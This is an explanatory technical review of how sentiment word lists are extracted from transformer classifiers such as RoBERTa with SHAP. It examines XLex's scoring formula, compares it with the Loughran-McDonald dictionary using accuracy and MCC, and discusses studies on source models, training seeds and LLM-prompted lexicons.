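The word "new" has about 100 times as much effect as "amp" by the net average, but about four times as much by the XLex score. The positive and negative effects of "amp" almost cancel, so its net average is close to zero. XLex averages the positive and negative effects separately and gives them different coefficients before subtracting, so the score for "amp" is still a fraction of the word's typical effect in one direction.

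The separate averages also discard how often each sign occurred. For example, two words might each appear 100 times and always shift the output by 0.1, but one pushes towards positive 99 times and the other 51 times, with the rest towards negative. Their net averages are +0.098 and +0.002, but XLex gives both a score of 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or +0.02. If two of the second word's occurrences changed from positive to negative, its score would become −0.02. A tiny change in the source texts can therefore reverse the sign of a word whose effects are balanced, without changing the size of its score.

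The label always has the same sign as the net average, since both depend on which sum is larger. The score can have the opposite sign, though it doesn't in any of the entries above. Suppose a word has a hundred positive occurrences averaging 0.01 and two negative ones averaging 0.4. The sums are 1.0 and 0.8, so the label is positive, but the score is 0.003 − 0.04, or −0.037.

The net average is the better choice for a lexicon meant to describe the model, because no other single number has a smaller squared error against the word's SHAP scores across the source sentences. The XLex formula might still classify more sentences correctly, since the researchers tuned its coefficients for that, but they did not compare it with the net average. Neither shows how much the word's effect varied from sentence to sentence. Fitting a linear model to the source model's outputs also gives fixed scores, without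 averaging.

### Reading a classification

Take the invented headline "China bans Apple for a year". The program drops "for" and "a", changes "bans" to "ban" and looks up the other words:

| Word | Score |
|---|---|
| china | +0.0094 |
| ban | −0.0167 |
| apple | +0.0315 |
| year | −0.0120 |
| Sum | +0.0122 |

The sum is above zero, so XLex classifies the headline as positive, although most readers would call it bad news, at least for Apple. The table shows that the error occurs because "apple" and "china" together outweigh "ban" and "year". Without "apple", the sum would be −0.0193 and the classification would be negative. These word scores fully explain the classification because the lexicon has no other parts.

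None of this explains what RoBERTa would do with the headline. The score for "apple" summarizes 255 occurrences in other sentences, and in 31 of them the word pushed the classification towards negative. It could well do so again in a headline where Apple is the target of a ban. To explain the model's decision, an analyst would have to run RoBERTa on the headline and compute SHAP scores for it. If RoBERTa classified the headline as negative, the table would explain the dictionary's positive classification but not the model's decision. If RoBERTa also classified it as positive, the analyst would still need to compare the word scores, because the model's classification might depend on different words.

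The size of the sum also should not be treated as a measure of the model's confidence, because a long sentence of ordinary words can have a large sum. XLex adds up the scores without dividing by the number of words, and many common business words have small positive scores. For example, "The company is a new group in the energy market" expresses no opinion, but its five listed words score +0.020 ("company"), +0.025 ("new"), +0.021 ("group"), +0.031 ("energy") and +0.010 ("market"), which add up to about +0.107. That is almost nine times the sum for the Apple headline, and adding "ban" six times would not quite make it negative.

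### Inspecting the list

The stored columns let a user check a lexicon before using it, starting with the number of occurrences. Rizinski and colleagues set no minimum, so a single sentence is enough to create an entry. "Abet", which usually means helping someone commit a crime, is negative in the Loughran-McDonald dictionary. In XLex it is positive, with a score of +0.025 from its only occurrence. That occurrence may not be the verb, because a tokenizer can split "Alphabet", the name of Google's parent company, and leave "abet", which the filters would keep as an English word. The source sentence would show whether this happened. In the combined lexicon, the expert label keeps the word's score negative, at about −0.092 (0.3 × 0.025 − 0.1).

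An average of two scores is not much more reliable than a single score. "Aboard" scored 0.21 in one sentence and 0.03 in another, and its average of 0.12 is higher than that of "apple" or "new". Sorting the lexicon by score alone would place such entries near the top.

"China" pushed towards positive in 213 occurrences and towards negative in 213, so its label is positive only because the positive effects were slightly stronger. "Chinese", which often appears in the same kinds of story, is labelled negative. Neither label is strong evidence of how the model treats news from China. "Apple" pushed towards positive in 88% of its occurrences, "trump" towards negative in 86% and "year" towards negative in 83%, so those labels are unlikely to be due to chance.

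Names, topics and technical artifacts in the lexicon are also worth checking. "Trump", "apple" and "china" are news topics that an expert would not put in a sentiment dictionary. "Peter" and "ken" are listed as negative. "Amp" is probably left over from `&amp;`, the web page code for an ampersand, because of a flaw in how the texts were collected. It occurs 568 times, almost as often as "new", which makes it one of the lexicon's most common words.

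An odd entry in the dictionary can come from noise, the source texts or a tendency of the model, and telling these causes apart requires different checks.

To check a word's score for noise, the analyst can split the source sentences in half and compute the score separately in each half. An entry whose score changes sign between the halves is unreliable. News should be split by date rather than at random, because dozens of headlines may report the same event, and if they fall in both halves, they will make a coincidence look like a stable pattern.

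A stable score can still depend on the choice of texts. "Year" might be negative because the Nasdaq news often used it in phrases like "the worst day this year", where the model treats the whole phrase as bad news. In texts where "record year" is common, the same model could give it a positive average. Running the same model on different texts would test this. Rizinski and colleagues already used one RoBERTa model to extract lexicons from three collections, so most of what the test needs exists. If a common word keeps its sign in all three, the mix of phrases in one collection is less likely to explain that sign.

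The analyst can test the source model for a tendency by replacing the word with a comparable one and running the model on both versions. If replacing "Apple" with "Samsung", "Nokia" and an invented company name in the same sentences lowers the output each time, the name itself raises the output. If the output stays the same, the model may only be responding to the presence of a company name. SHAP cannot separate these two cases because it compares the name with a gap. The swapped sentences are also ordinary text, so they avoid the distortion that masking can cause. RoBERTa needed about 0.6 seconds per sentence on the basic processor that Rizinski and colleagues used for their speed tests, so testing one replacement in every sentence with "Apple" would take around five minutes.

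*Interpreting Text Classifiers by Learning Context-sensitive Influence of Words* (Kumar, Dixit and Shah, 2021) introduces MOXIE, a faster way to run such swaps on a large scale. MOXIE trains a second network to predict how the source model's internal representation of a sentence changes when a given word fills a gap. This network processes the sentences and the words separately and stores the results, so combining a new word with thousands of stored sentences takes less than a second, which is about 450 times as fast as running the source model.

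Kumar and colleagues used it on a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews to look for bias against certain groups. The second network found 709 contexts in which it predicted that "straight" would lead to a positive classification and "lesbian" to a negative one. It predicted the reverse in only 18. When they ran the source model on the 709 contexts, it gave a positive answer with "straight" in 65% of them and a negative answer with "lesbian" in 76%, so both predictions must have been right in at least 41% of the contexts and at most 65%. The bias was real, but the fast method overstated how many contexts it affected, so any swap that matters should be repeated on the source model.

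A lexicon entry could have suggested this bias but not established it. A negative score for "lesbian" might have come from the films that reviewers were describing. The swaps rule this out because everything else in the sentence stays the same.

### Lexicons built from attention weights

Financial lexicons can be built from attention weights as well as from SHAP values. In *Neural Network Translated into Bag-of-Words*, Iwasaki, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a hierarchical attention network on reports by financial analysts, related the trained attention weights to individual words and compiled the results as a short lexicon. The network is not a transformer, though it also uses attention. It weights the words in each sentence to build a sentence vector, then weights the sentences to build a document vector.

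Iwasaki and colleagues trained the network to predict cumulative abnormal returns, a different task from that of the RoBERTa model behind XLex. These returns measure how far a share's return over several days departs from the expected return. A word can get a high weight because it helps predict investors' reactions, even if no reader would call it positive or negative. The resulting lexicon is closer to the purpose for which Loughran and McDonald tested their dictionary. The researchers report that it did better than that dictionary on new reports and also worked on transcripts of earnings calls.

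Attention weights have no sign, so the positive and negative labels in a lexicon built from them must come from somewhere else. Fu (2020), in *Sentiment Lexicon Induction and Interpretable Multiple-instance Learning in Financial Markets*, built a dictionary for companies' conference calls with another attention-based network. The network ranked the words, and Fu sorted the top 50 word roots into positive and negative by hand. The signs in such a dictionary reflect a person's judgement, so if the model had treated a favourable-sounding word as a warning, the dictionary would still list it as positive and nobody would notice.

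Ranking words separately for each class does not fully solve the problem. *Using attention methods to predict judicial outcomes* (2022) ranked the words in court rulings on corruption and homicide by attention weight, with one list for acquittals and another for convictions. Some words appeared near the top of both. A word ranks high on the conviction list if it received a lot of attention in rulings that ended in conviction, even if it counted against conviction. The paper also did not average the weights, so a word could appear several times in one list with different weights. XLex would have combined these occurrences into a single entry and kept the opposing evidence beside it.

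Some researchers check attention-based word lists against existing dictionaries. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes FISHQA, a hierarchical attention network that detects loan arrears from financial text and highlights the words it weighted most. One evaluation measured how many of the highlighted words were in lexicons and expert lists, and how many of the listed words the network had highlighted. This tests plausibility, so a network that had learned to rely on "apple" or "amp" would score lower for highlighting them, even though the highlighting would accurately show where its attention went.

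## Choosing the source model and the scoring method

XLex comes from one type of model, RoBERTa, and one scoring method, SHAP. In 2022 Geng and colleagues tested whether more accurate classifiers yield better word lists, using five types of model. The two transformers classified unfamiliar texts best, but their word lists did no better than those of much simpler models, and often did worse.

### The models, the texts and the calibration

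Two of the five models, a support vector machine and a feed-forward network, ignore word order. Both represent each word by a fixed vector of 300 numbers and average the vectors of all the words in a text. The support vector machine then applies a linear formula to the average, while the feed-forward network passes it through several layers. The researchers scored each word by feeding its vector alone to the trained model.

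The other three models use context. One is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. Each word's score was its average attention weight in texts labelled positive minus its average attention weight in texts labelled negative, so the signs in this list come from the human labels, not the model's output. The other two are DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model behind XLex. Geng and colleagues scored words with both masking and Partition SHAP, producing two lists for each transformer. As a baseline, they built a list without a neural network, mainly from the correlation between how often a word occurs in a text and the text's label.

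The models were trained on Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews of food and of toys, and texts labelled for joy, fear, anger, sadness or surprise. The models and lexicons were tested on held-out texts from the same corpus and on other corpora, including film reviews, song lyrics and dialogue.

To classify a text with a lexicon, the researchers averaged the scores of its listed words and entered the average into a logistic regression, which turns a number into a probability. They fitted this regression on a small labelled sample from the corpus they were about to test, and did the same with the source models' outputs. This calibration finds the boundary between the classes. In a corpus of enthusiastic reviews, even the unfavourable ones might average +0.1, and a rule that labels every average above zero as positive would misclassify them. XLex has no calibration step, so a lexicon used without one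 on a new kind of text could do worse than these results suggest.

### A better classifier did not give a better list

The table shows the average F1 score across the sentiment and emotion tasks. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of positive texts it finds, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Source model | Scoring method | Model, same corpus | Lexicon, same corpus | Model, other corpora | Lexicon, other corpora |
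|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Word counts | – | 0.714 | – | 0.598 |
| Support vector machine | Single-word input | 0.791 | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.684 |
| Feed-forward network | Single-word input | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.654 |
| LSTM | Attention | 0.899 | 0.756 | 0.654 | 0.609 |
| DistilBERT | Masking | 0.825 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.650 |
| DistilBERT | SHAP | 0.825 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.641 |
| RoBERTa | Masking | 0.851 | 0.754 | 0.768 | 0.617 |
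| RoBERTa | SHAP | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.768 | 0.649 |

As a classifier, RoBERTa beat the support vector machine by 0.060 on the same corpus and by 0.081 on other corpora. But RoBERTa's better list, the one from SHAP, scored below the support vector machine's list, by 0.005 on the same corpus and by 0.035 on other corpora. The 0.005 difference could easily be chance (p = 0.55), but the 0.035 difference is unlikely to be (p = 0.002).

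On other corpora, the feed-forward network's list did not clearly outperform RoBERTa's SHAP list (p = 0.60), so the evidence that simple models produce lists that work better on new corpora comes mostly from the support vector machine. RoBERTa's masking list did poorly on these corpora, and its lead over plain word counts (0.617 against 0.598) could also be due to chance.

The pattern is the same for sentiment alone. On the three review corpora, RoBERTa scored 0.919, its two lists 0.826 and 0.841, and the support vector machine's list 0.851. On other sentiment corpora, RoBERTa scored 0.804, its lists 0.645 and 0.675, and the support vector machine's list 0.717. The highest model score in the table, the LSTM's 0.899, comes from the emotion tasks. On reviews, the LSTM scored 0.879, well below RoBERTa.

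### Why the transformer's advantage disappears

Geng and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of context in a word list. RoBERTa classifies better because it takes account of the surrounding words, and a list with one score per word discards that information. Models that don't use context lose little when they are reduced to such a list.

For the support vector machine, this follows from the arithmetic. Let v₁ to vₙ be the vectors of a text's n words, and let u and b be the numbers that the machine learned in training. Then:

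u · (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n + b = [(u · v₁ + b) + … + (u · vₙ + b)]/n

For a support vector machine of this kind, the output for a text equals the average of its outputs for the single words, which is how the lexicon scores a text. A lexicon that includes every word therefore reproduces the model exactly. Because the model is already a lexicon in another form, its small losses (0.012 and 0.003) are weak evidence of how well extraction works on models that lack this property.

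The loss of context explains why RoBERTa's list is no better than the others, but not why it is worse on new corpora, since every list lacks context. One likely reason is that training the support vector machine amounts to searching for fixed word scores that classify well when averaged, which neither RoBERTa's training nor SHAP does.

Rare words may be another reason, because a transformer-based score for a word that occurs once depends entirely on that one text. The two simpler models compute a score from the word's vector, which resembles the vectors of words with similar meanings, so a rare synonym of "awful" gets a similar score to "awful".

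The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the simple models differed from the transformers in their word vectors and scoring method as well as in their use of context. Feeding single words to RoBERTa would have changed the method while keeping the model the same, but Geng and colleagues did not do this. The word counts also ignored context and gave poor results, so ignoring context isn't enough to produce a good list.

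### What human raters thought of the words

The researchers also asked crowd workers to judge the 100 most positive and 100 most negative words in each sentiment list. They counted a word as reasonable if workers said in at least 80% of responses that it described the sentiment or was related to it. The researchers evaluated words that occurred at least five times in the training corpus separately from words that occurred once.

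| Source model and scoring method | Frequent words judged reasonable | One-time words judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, single-word input | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| LSTM, attention | 59.7% | 11.5% |
| Support vector machine, single-word input | 59.5% | 31.2% |
| DistilBERT, masking | 56.2% | 17.5% |
| RoBERTa, SHAP | 35.8% | 15.2% |
| RoBERTa, masking | 35.4% | 12.2% |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 35.4% | 11.2% |
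| Word counts | 32.9% | 7.0% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that lists from context-free models make more sense to people. The difference is clear only for words that occur once, which fits the explanation about rare words. For frequent words, the LSTM's list did as well as the support vector machine's, and DistilBERT's masking list did almost as well. DistilBERT's score fell by 21 percentage points when the researchers switched from masking to SHAP, although the two lists classify about equally well. In the emotion lists, between 18% and 23% of frequent words passed for every neural model, and RoBERTa with SHAP had the highest share.

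These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. DistilBERT's masking list for Yelp has "overcharging" among its most positive words and "tastiest" among its most negative. Both scores look wrong but may be faithful to the model. If a reviewer wrote that a mechanic did the job "without overcharging", masking "overcharging" could well lower the model's output, so a positive score would be correct. "Tastiest" could have got its score from "not the tastiest". Either entry could equally be noise from one or two odd sentences. The crowd workers saw only the words, so they could not tell whether a strange entry was faithful or noise.

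The feed-forward network's list has no entries of this kind near the top because each of its words was scored alone. Its top positive words are "bookmarked", "expertly" and "terrific". This makes the list plausible, but it is not evidence that the list describes the network better than DistilBERT's list describes DistilBERT.

### Lists that disagree

Geng and colleagues then correlated the word scores of every pair of lists. They report an average correlation of 0.88 for context-free models and a range of 0.11 to 0.63 for context-aware ones. The 0.88 comes from a single pair, the support vector machine and the feed-forward network, which shared the same word vectors and scoring method. The word-count list, which also ignores context, had correlations of only 0.27 and 0.30 with those models' lists.

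The pairs are more informative when sorted by what differs between them:

| What differs | Lists compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Support vector machine and feed-forward network, single-word input | 0.88 |
| Model only | DistilBERT and RoBERTa, SHAP | 0.63 |
| Model only | DistilBERT and RoBERTa, masking | 0.32 |
| Method only | RoBERTa, masking and SHAP | 0.33 |
| Method only | DistilBERT, masking and SHAP | 0.22 |
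| Both | DistilBERT with SHAP and RoBERTa with masking | 0.11 |

If DistilBERT and RoBERTa rely on different words, faithful lists should differ, so a low correlation between the two models' lists may be a good sign. Differences between models can't explain the correlations of 0.22 and 0.33, though, because both lists in each comparison come from the same model. Those disagreements must come from the scoring methods, which either measure different effects or produce noisy scores. Rare words probably add much of the noise, and repeating the comparison with only frequent words would show how much.

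For these transformers, the choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Both SHAP lists correlated more with the plain word counts (0.42 for DistilBERT and 0.37 for RoBERTa) than with the masking list from their own model. The transformers may have learned the same associations that the counts capture, and SHAP may recover them better than masking does. Another possibility is that averaging SHAP scores mainly recovers which words occur with which label in the training texts. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

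RoBERTa's two lists agree only weakly on the words' sentiment, yet their accuracy on the same corpus is similar, at 0.754 and 0.774. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which list describes the model better. Anyone who publishes a lexicon as a description of RoBERTa should name the scoring method, and preferably run a second one and flag the words whose sign changes.

### The same model trained twice

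Word scores can also change when the type of model, the data and the method all stay the same. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training texts, and a number called the seed fixes them. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, used different seeds to fine-tune CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to tell opinion pieces from news reports on a Belgian broadcaster's website. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but layer-wise relevance propagation gave them different word scores, even for articles that they all classified the same way. A logistic regression on linguistic features gave the same explanation every time but was slightly less accurate.

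Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models for each of several tasks to find out when this happens. They compared equally accurate models on texts that they all classified the same way, and correlated each model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores. In the simplest task, the ten-word sentences in one class contained "John" and those in the other contained "James", and the correlation was almost 1. When the second class had a random word in place of a name, the correlation for its sentences fell to around 0.7. Only the absence of "John" identified that class, and relevance propagation cannot give a score to a missing word.

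On real texts, scores were less stable for separating opinion from news than for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts also differed in length and language. Neither study covers sentiment. Some negative reviews contain distinctive words such as "terrible", but others are negative mainly because they lack praise, and the scores for words in these are likely to vary more from one training run to the next.

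Relevance propagation always gives the same scores for the same model and text, so this variation reflects differences between the trained models. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways. An auditor only needs the list to describe the model in service and can ignore the other seeds. Someone who wants to say what RoBERTa learns from financial news in general should train several copies and report how much each word's score varies between them. The average scores may not exactly describe any of those copies.

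Someone who only wants a good word list can choose any source model. The 2022 results favour a support vector machine or a feed-forward network on word vectors for this purpose, and Loncour and colleagues also recommend simpler models wherever they don't reduce accuracy. Someone who needs to explain a transformer already in use has to extract the list from that transformer, because a list from a support vector machine would explain the support vector machine instead, even if it classified better.

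### Asking a language model for the scores

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2022 comparison on newer models. In much of the recent work on lexicons, researchers instead ask a large language model to assign the scores. For *Graph-Based Lexical Sentiment Propagation Algorithm*, Ban Kirigin, Bujačić Babić and Perak (2025) sent GPT-4 49,338 Croatian words, five at a time, and asked for a sentiment score between −1 and 1 for each. The scores clustered at zero, with smaller peaks at a few other values.

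Ban Kirigin and colleagues compared some of GPT-4's scores with a second lexicon, which they had built by passing scores from an existing dictionary along a network of related words. Several words were positive in one lexicon and negative in the other. Anyone can trace a score in the network back to the neighbouring words that produced it, but nobody can trace GPT-4's scores. The researchers did not test which lexicon was more accurate because, they argued, sentiment has no objective standard.

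*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that language models match people's ratings of words better for pleasantness and emotional intensity than for sensory qualities such as taste and smell. For *Emotional Lexicons* (2026), Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch asked eight open models to rate how strongly Russian words evoke particular emotions. On 1,800 nouns, the best model's ratings deviated from the average human rating by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, less than the 1.16 points by which individual people's ratings varied.

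Agreement was worst for words that name emotions, which matter most in a sentiment lexicon. Averaged over the models, the deviation was about 1.3 for these words and 0.85 for neutral words such as "parking". A Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters had the best F1 against a lexicon compiled from expert sources, at 0.79. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.53 when prompted as a linguist and 0.68 when prompted as an ordinary native speaker, so its list depended heavily on a detail of the prompt's wording. These models were already dated in 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

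Better ratings would not make a prompted lexicon an explanation of the model's decisions. A prompted score is the model's response to a question about a word, and it can differ from the word's attribution score in a text, just as a person who calls "cheap" a positive word may still read "it felt cheap" as a complaint. A prompted lexicon is closer to an expert dictionary, with ratings from a language model instead of an expert. It will usually look plausible because the model learned from what people write about words.

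The scores are even harder to trace when a language model only edits the list. In *TriLex*, Nkongolo, Vorster and colleagues (2025) started from a French and Ciluba lexicon, translated it into several South African languages and compared its scores with word statistics from a Zulu corpus. Where the two conflicted, Google's Gemini assigned a new score. They use the result to train and test other classifiers, and the scores' mixed origin does no harm there, but if the lexicon were used as an explanation, there would be no single model for it to explain.

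Prompted lexicons are thus an easy option for languages without a good dictionary, but they don't change the advice for explaining a classifier, even one that is itself a prompted language model. The model's ratings of single words would be a hypothesis about how it classifies texts. The analyst would still have to change words in real texts and check whether the model's answers change as the ratings predict.

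## Comparing accuracy with expert dictionaries

Rizinski and colleagues compared XLex with the Loughran-McDonald dictionary on financial sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. On average across their tests, XLex classified 72.7% of the sentences correctly and the dictionary 29.6%. The dictionary scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing because it had no answer for most of the sentences, and the researchers counted every missing answer as an error.

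### The test and its results

The largest of the three extracted lexicons, from the Nasdaq news, has 5,751 words. The one from neutral sentences has 3,313, and the one from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences about companies listed in Helsinki, has 2,729. Lemmatizing the Loughran-McDonald dictionary merged its inflected forms, which left 1,731 entries for this comparison, only 246 of them positive.

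The researchers tested the lexicons on 885 other PhraseBank sentences, 353 headlines from the 2017 SemEval research competition, 201 sentences from the financial collection FiQA, and a merged set of 1,542 PhraseBank and FiQA sentences. They tested a normalized and an unnormalized version of each lexicon but did not test the PhraseBank lexicon on the PhraseBank set, for a total of 22 runs. The table shows the average accuracy for the lexicons extracted from RoBERTa.

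| Lexicon | All sentences | Sentences the expert dictionary could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran-McDonald | 0.296 | 0.766 |
| XLex | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Both combined | 0.746 | 0.793 |

They repeated the tests with lexicons extracted from FinBERT, a BERT model specialized for financial text. On all sentences, XLex scored 0.759 and the combination 0.775. On the sentences that the expert dictionary could classify, XLex scored 0.756 and the combination 0.797.

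### Sentences without an answer

The dictionary could not classify 59% of the PhraseBank sentences, 61% of the merged set, 63% of the SemEval headlines and 65% of the FiQA sentences, because they contained no listed words or their positive and negative words cancelled out. The extracted lexicons failed to classify at most a few sentences in each set.

The dictionary classified 129 of the 353 SemEval headlines and got 97 right, so its accuracy is 0.752 on the headlines it classified and 0.275 on all of them. XLex's normalized Nasdaq lexicon classified every headline and got 263 right, including 93 of the 129 that the dictionary classified and 170 of the other 224. XLex was therefore slightly less accurate on the headlines that both classified, and its overall lead came entirely from those the dictionary could not classify.

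Better coverage helps users who need an answer for every headline. But a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one, because the user can see that it is missing and pass the sentence to a person or a slower model. A single accuracy figure counts both as errors. It also counts each correct XLex answer on the remaining sentences in full, even if a crude guess would have done as well.

### Always answering "positive"

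In each of the four evaluation sets, most sentences are positive. A program that always answers "positive" would score 0.875 on the PhraseBank set, 0.802 on the merged set, 0.765 on SemEval and 0.692 on FiQA. This majority baseline averages 0.775 over the 22 runs, higher than XLex (0.727) or the combination (0.746).

The RoBERTa version of XLex beats this baseline in three of the six FiQA runs and in no others. In the best of these, it gets 145 sentences right, six more than the baseline. The FinBERT version beats the baseline in all six FiQA runs but in no others. When combined with the expert dictionary, it only equals the baseline on average.

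Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is so common. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this by requiring a classifier to do well on both labels:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative sentences that the classifier labels correctly. FP is the number of negative sentences it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive sentences it labels negative. The score is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives every sentence the same label, however common that label is.

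*FinLex*, by Das, Donini and colleagues, contains an extreme example of the difference between accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They used the Loughran-McDonald word lists to detect tweets about disasters, a task the lists weren't designed for. The accuracy was 0.82, but the MCC was only 0.03. Because 81% of the tweets had nothing to do with disasters, labelling every tweet as unrelated would have given an accuracy of 0.81.

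By this measure, XLex does have some skill. Its average MCC on all sentences is about 0.31, against 0.22 for the expert dictionary and 0.41 for the combination. (The calculation treats a missing answer as a third label, which is always wrong here.) But on the sentences the expert dictionary could classify, its average is about 0.55, against 0.39 for XLex and 0.58 for the combination. On these sentences, the dictionary scored higher than the RoBERTa version of XLex in all 22 runs and higher than the FinBERT version in 20. The two looked nearly equal in accuracy (0.766 and 0.744) because accuracy gave so much weight to positive sentences.

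In the most accurate run, the combined lexicon labelled 84.3% of the PhraseBank sentences correctly and found 72% of the negative ones. It still had the same weakness, because only 43% of the sentences it labelled negative were negative.

Rizinski and colleagues also report F1 scores, but these are hard to compare between runs. Each score is an average over the labels that occur, and a single unclassified text adds "neutral" as a third label with a score of zero. On SemEval, the unnormalized lexicon from neutral sentences failed to classify one headline and had an F1 of 0.434, while the Nasdaq lexicon classified them all and had an F1 of 0.672. Their accuracies were much closer, at 0.722 and 0.745, so most of the gap in F1 comes from that one headline.

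### Giving the expert dictionary a default answer

A better test of XLex's extra coverage is to give the expert dictionary a default label for the sentences it can't classify. Rizinski and colleagues did not try this, but the result can be calculated from the accuracy, F1 and MCC they report. Of the 224 SemEval headlines that the dictionary left unclassified, 195 must be positive and 29 negative. Labelling them all positive would give 195 correct answers, compared with XLex's 170.

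The same calculation works for the other three sets. The table gives accuracy, with MCC in brackets. The figures for XLex and the combination use the normalized Nasdaq lexicon, which had the highest average accuracy of the lexicons from RoBERTa.

| Evaluation set | Always "positive" | Loughran-McDonald, "positive" if no answer | XLex | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 0.875 (0) | 0.840 (0.34) | 0.836 (0.36) | 0.843 (0.45) |
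| PhraseBank and FiQA | 0.802 (0) | 0.805 (0.37) | 0.761 (0.31) | 0.776 (0.42) |
| SemEval | 0.765 (0) | 0.827 (0.51) | 0.745 (0.33) | 0.765 (0.48) |
| FiQA | 0.692 (0) | 0.736 (0.31) | 0.721 (0.37) | 0.731 (0.43) |

When missing answers are replaced with a default answer instead of being counted as errors, the expert dictionary is more accurate than XLex on all four sets and more accurate than the combination on three. The reported gain of 43 percentage points over the dictionary then disappears.

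The MCC figures are more favorable to the extracted lexicon. On every set except SemEval, the combination has a higher MCC than the dictionary with a default answer, so XLex's scores carry information about sentences that contain no Loughran-McDonald words. This is better evidence for using XLex to extend an expert dictionary than to replace one. The default answer also depends on knowing that most sentences are positive, and it would do badly on a collection of mostly bad news.

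### Tuning and neutral sentences

Rizinski and colleagues tuned the coefficients in the XLex formula on the same four datasets they used for the final results. In an earlier search, they had chosen the average SHAP value as the feature over a word's frequency or the ratio of its positive and negative averages. The expert dictionary has nothing to tune, so only XLex and the combination could benefit. The benefit is probably small, because the researchers chose just three numbers and used them for every dataset, but measuring it would require testing on new sentences.

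The absence of neutral sentences from the evaluation sets matters more, because neutral sentences are common in practice. Annotators labelled 2,879 of the full PhraseBank's 4,846 sentences (59%) neutral. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) ran FinBERT on 143,755 financial news articles from 2025. The average article had about 49 sentences, of which FinBERT classified 37 as neutral.

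XLex labels a sentence neutral only if its score is exactly zero, which almost never happens. On a collection with the PhraseBank's mix of labels, it would therefore get nearly every neutral sentence wrong, and its accuracy could hardly exceed 41% even if it made no other mistakes. The expert dictionary would do better because giving no answer is correct for a neutral sentence. If it left the same share of neutral sentences unanswered as of positive and negative ones, its accuracy would be about 47%. The actual figure would probably be higher, because neutral sentences probably contain fewer sentiment words.

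XLex could treat small scores as neutral, but the best threshold would depend on the length of the text, because long sentences accumulate larger totals. The evaluation sets can't show how well this would work.

### Missing words and diluted words

Rizinski and colleagues looked at PhraseBank sentences that only one of the two lexicons classified correctly. In one, the engineering company Metso has completed an acquisition for an undisclosed sum. The expert dictionary contains only one word from this sentence, "undisclosed", which it lists as negative, so it labels the sentence negative. In another, the average price of Nokia's phones declined but the profit margin on them rose from 13% to more than 22%. The dictionary lists "decline" but has no entry for the rise, so it labels this sentence negative too. XLex has scores for many more of the words in both sentences and labels both positive,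 as the annotators did.

Each of these two sentences contains one word from the dictionary, so both count as covered, although one word was too little evidence. Requiring at least two listed words would turn the two errors into missing answers, but it would also remove correct answers that depend on a single word.

The expert dictionary correctly classifies some sentences that XLex gets wrong. One is about the airline Finnair starting temporary layoffs of cabin crew. The dictionary lists "layoffs" as negative, but XLex misclassifies the sentence because its total also includes other words. Another is about an expected annual improvement of 2 million euros in a division's results, which the dictionary labels correctly because of the word "improvement".

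In the Nasdaq lexicon, neutral words can weaken the effect of strong ones. "Good" scores at most +0.045 and "gain" at most +0.047, while "power", which usually just names an industry, scores +0.039. "Defeat" scores no lower than −0.023, so one mention of "power" more than cancels it.

The combined lexicon classifies the Finnair sentence and the improvement sentence correctly. It gives the experts' labels extra weight, so "layoffs" outweighs several ordinary business words, and it uses the extracted scores for words missing from the expert dictionary. This may be why it did at least as well as either lexicon alone in most of the tests. However, Rizinski and colleagues discuss only four sentences in detail, too few to show how common each kind of error is.

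### Speed and size

The Nasdaq lexicon takes up 363 kilobytes, compared with 418 megabytes for FinBERT and 1.32 gigabytes for RoBERTa. On a basic processor, XLex classified the 1,542 sentences of the merged set in about 11.5 seconds, while FinBERT took 232 seconds and RoBERTa 960. On average across all the speed tests, XLex was about 21 times as fast as FinBERT and 87 times as fast as RoBERTa.

A graphics processor narrows the gap considerably, making RoBERTa about 26 times faster and FinBERT nearly 12 times faster. RoBERTa then takes only about three times as long as XLex does on the basic processor, and FinBERT takes less than twice as long. XLex could also be faster than these tests suggest, because the tested program processes one sentence at a time.

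Extraction also takes time. SHAP needed 23 hours to score the Nasdaq sentences with RoBERTa and 10 hours with FinBERT. In those 23 hours, RoBERTa could have classified about 3.5 million sentences at the measured speeds. Building a lexicon for speed therefore makes sense for a very large or continuous stream of text, or for a device that can't run the model. XLex has no size or speed advantage over the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, since both are word lists that a program searches.

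### Other automatically built lexicons

Other researchers have compared automatically built word lists with the Loughran-McDonald dictionary on texts that include neutral sentences. Das and colleagues built FinLex from word vectors, without training a sentiment classifier. The user supplies a pair of words, such as "positive" and "negative", and the program collects up to 1,000 words with the most similar vectors for each. It then drops words that are missing from a standard word list and assigns any word collected for both to the one with the more similar vector.

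The researchers tested FinLex on 2,264 PhraseBank sentences whose labels all the annotators agreed on, 61% of them neutral. For each sentence, they computed the share of words found in each of FinLex's four lists (positive, negative, uncertain and litigious) and trained an ensemble of classifiers on these four numbers. They did the same with the Loughran-McDonald lists. For comparison, they also trained the ensemble on the frequencies of all the words in the sentences.

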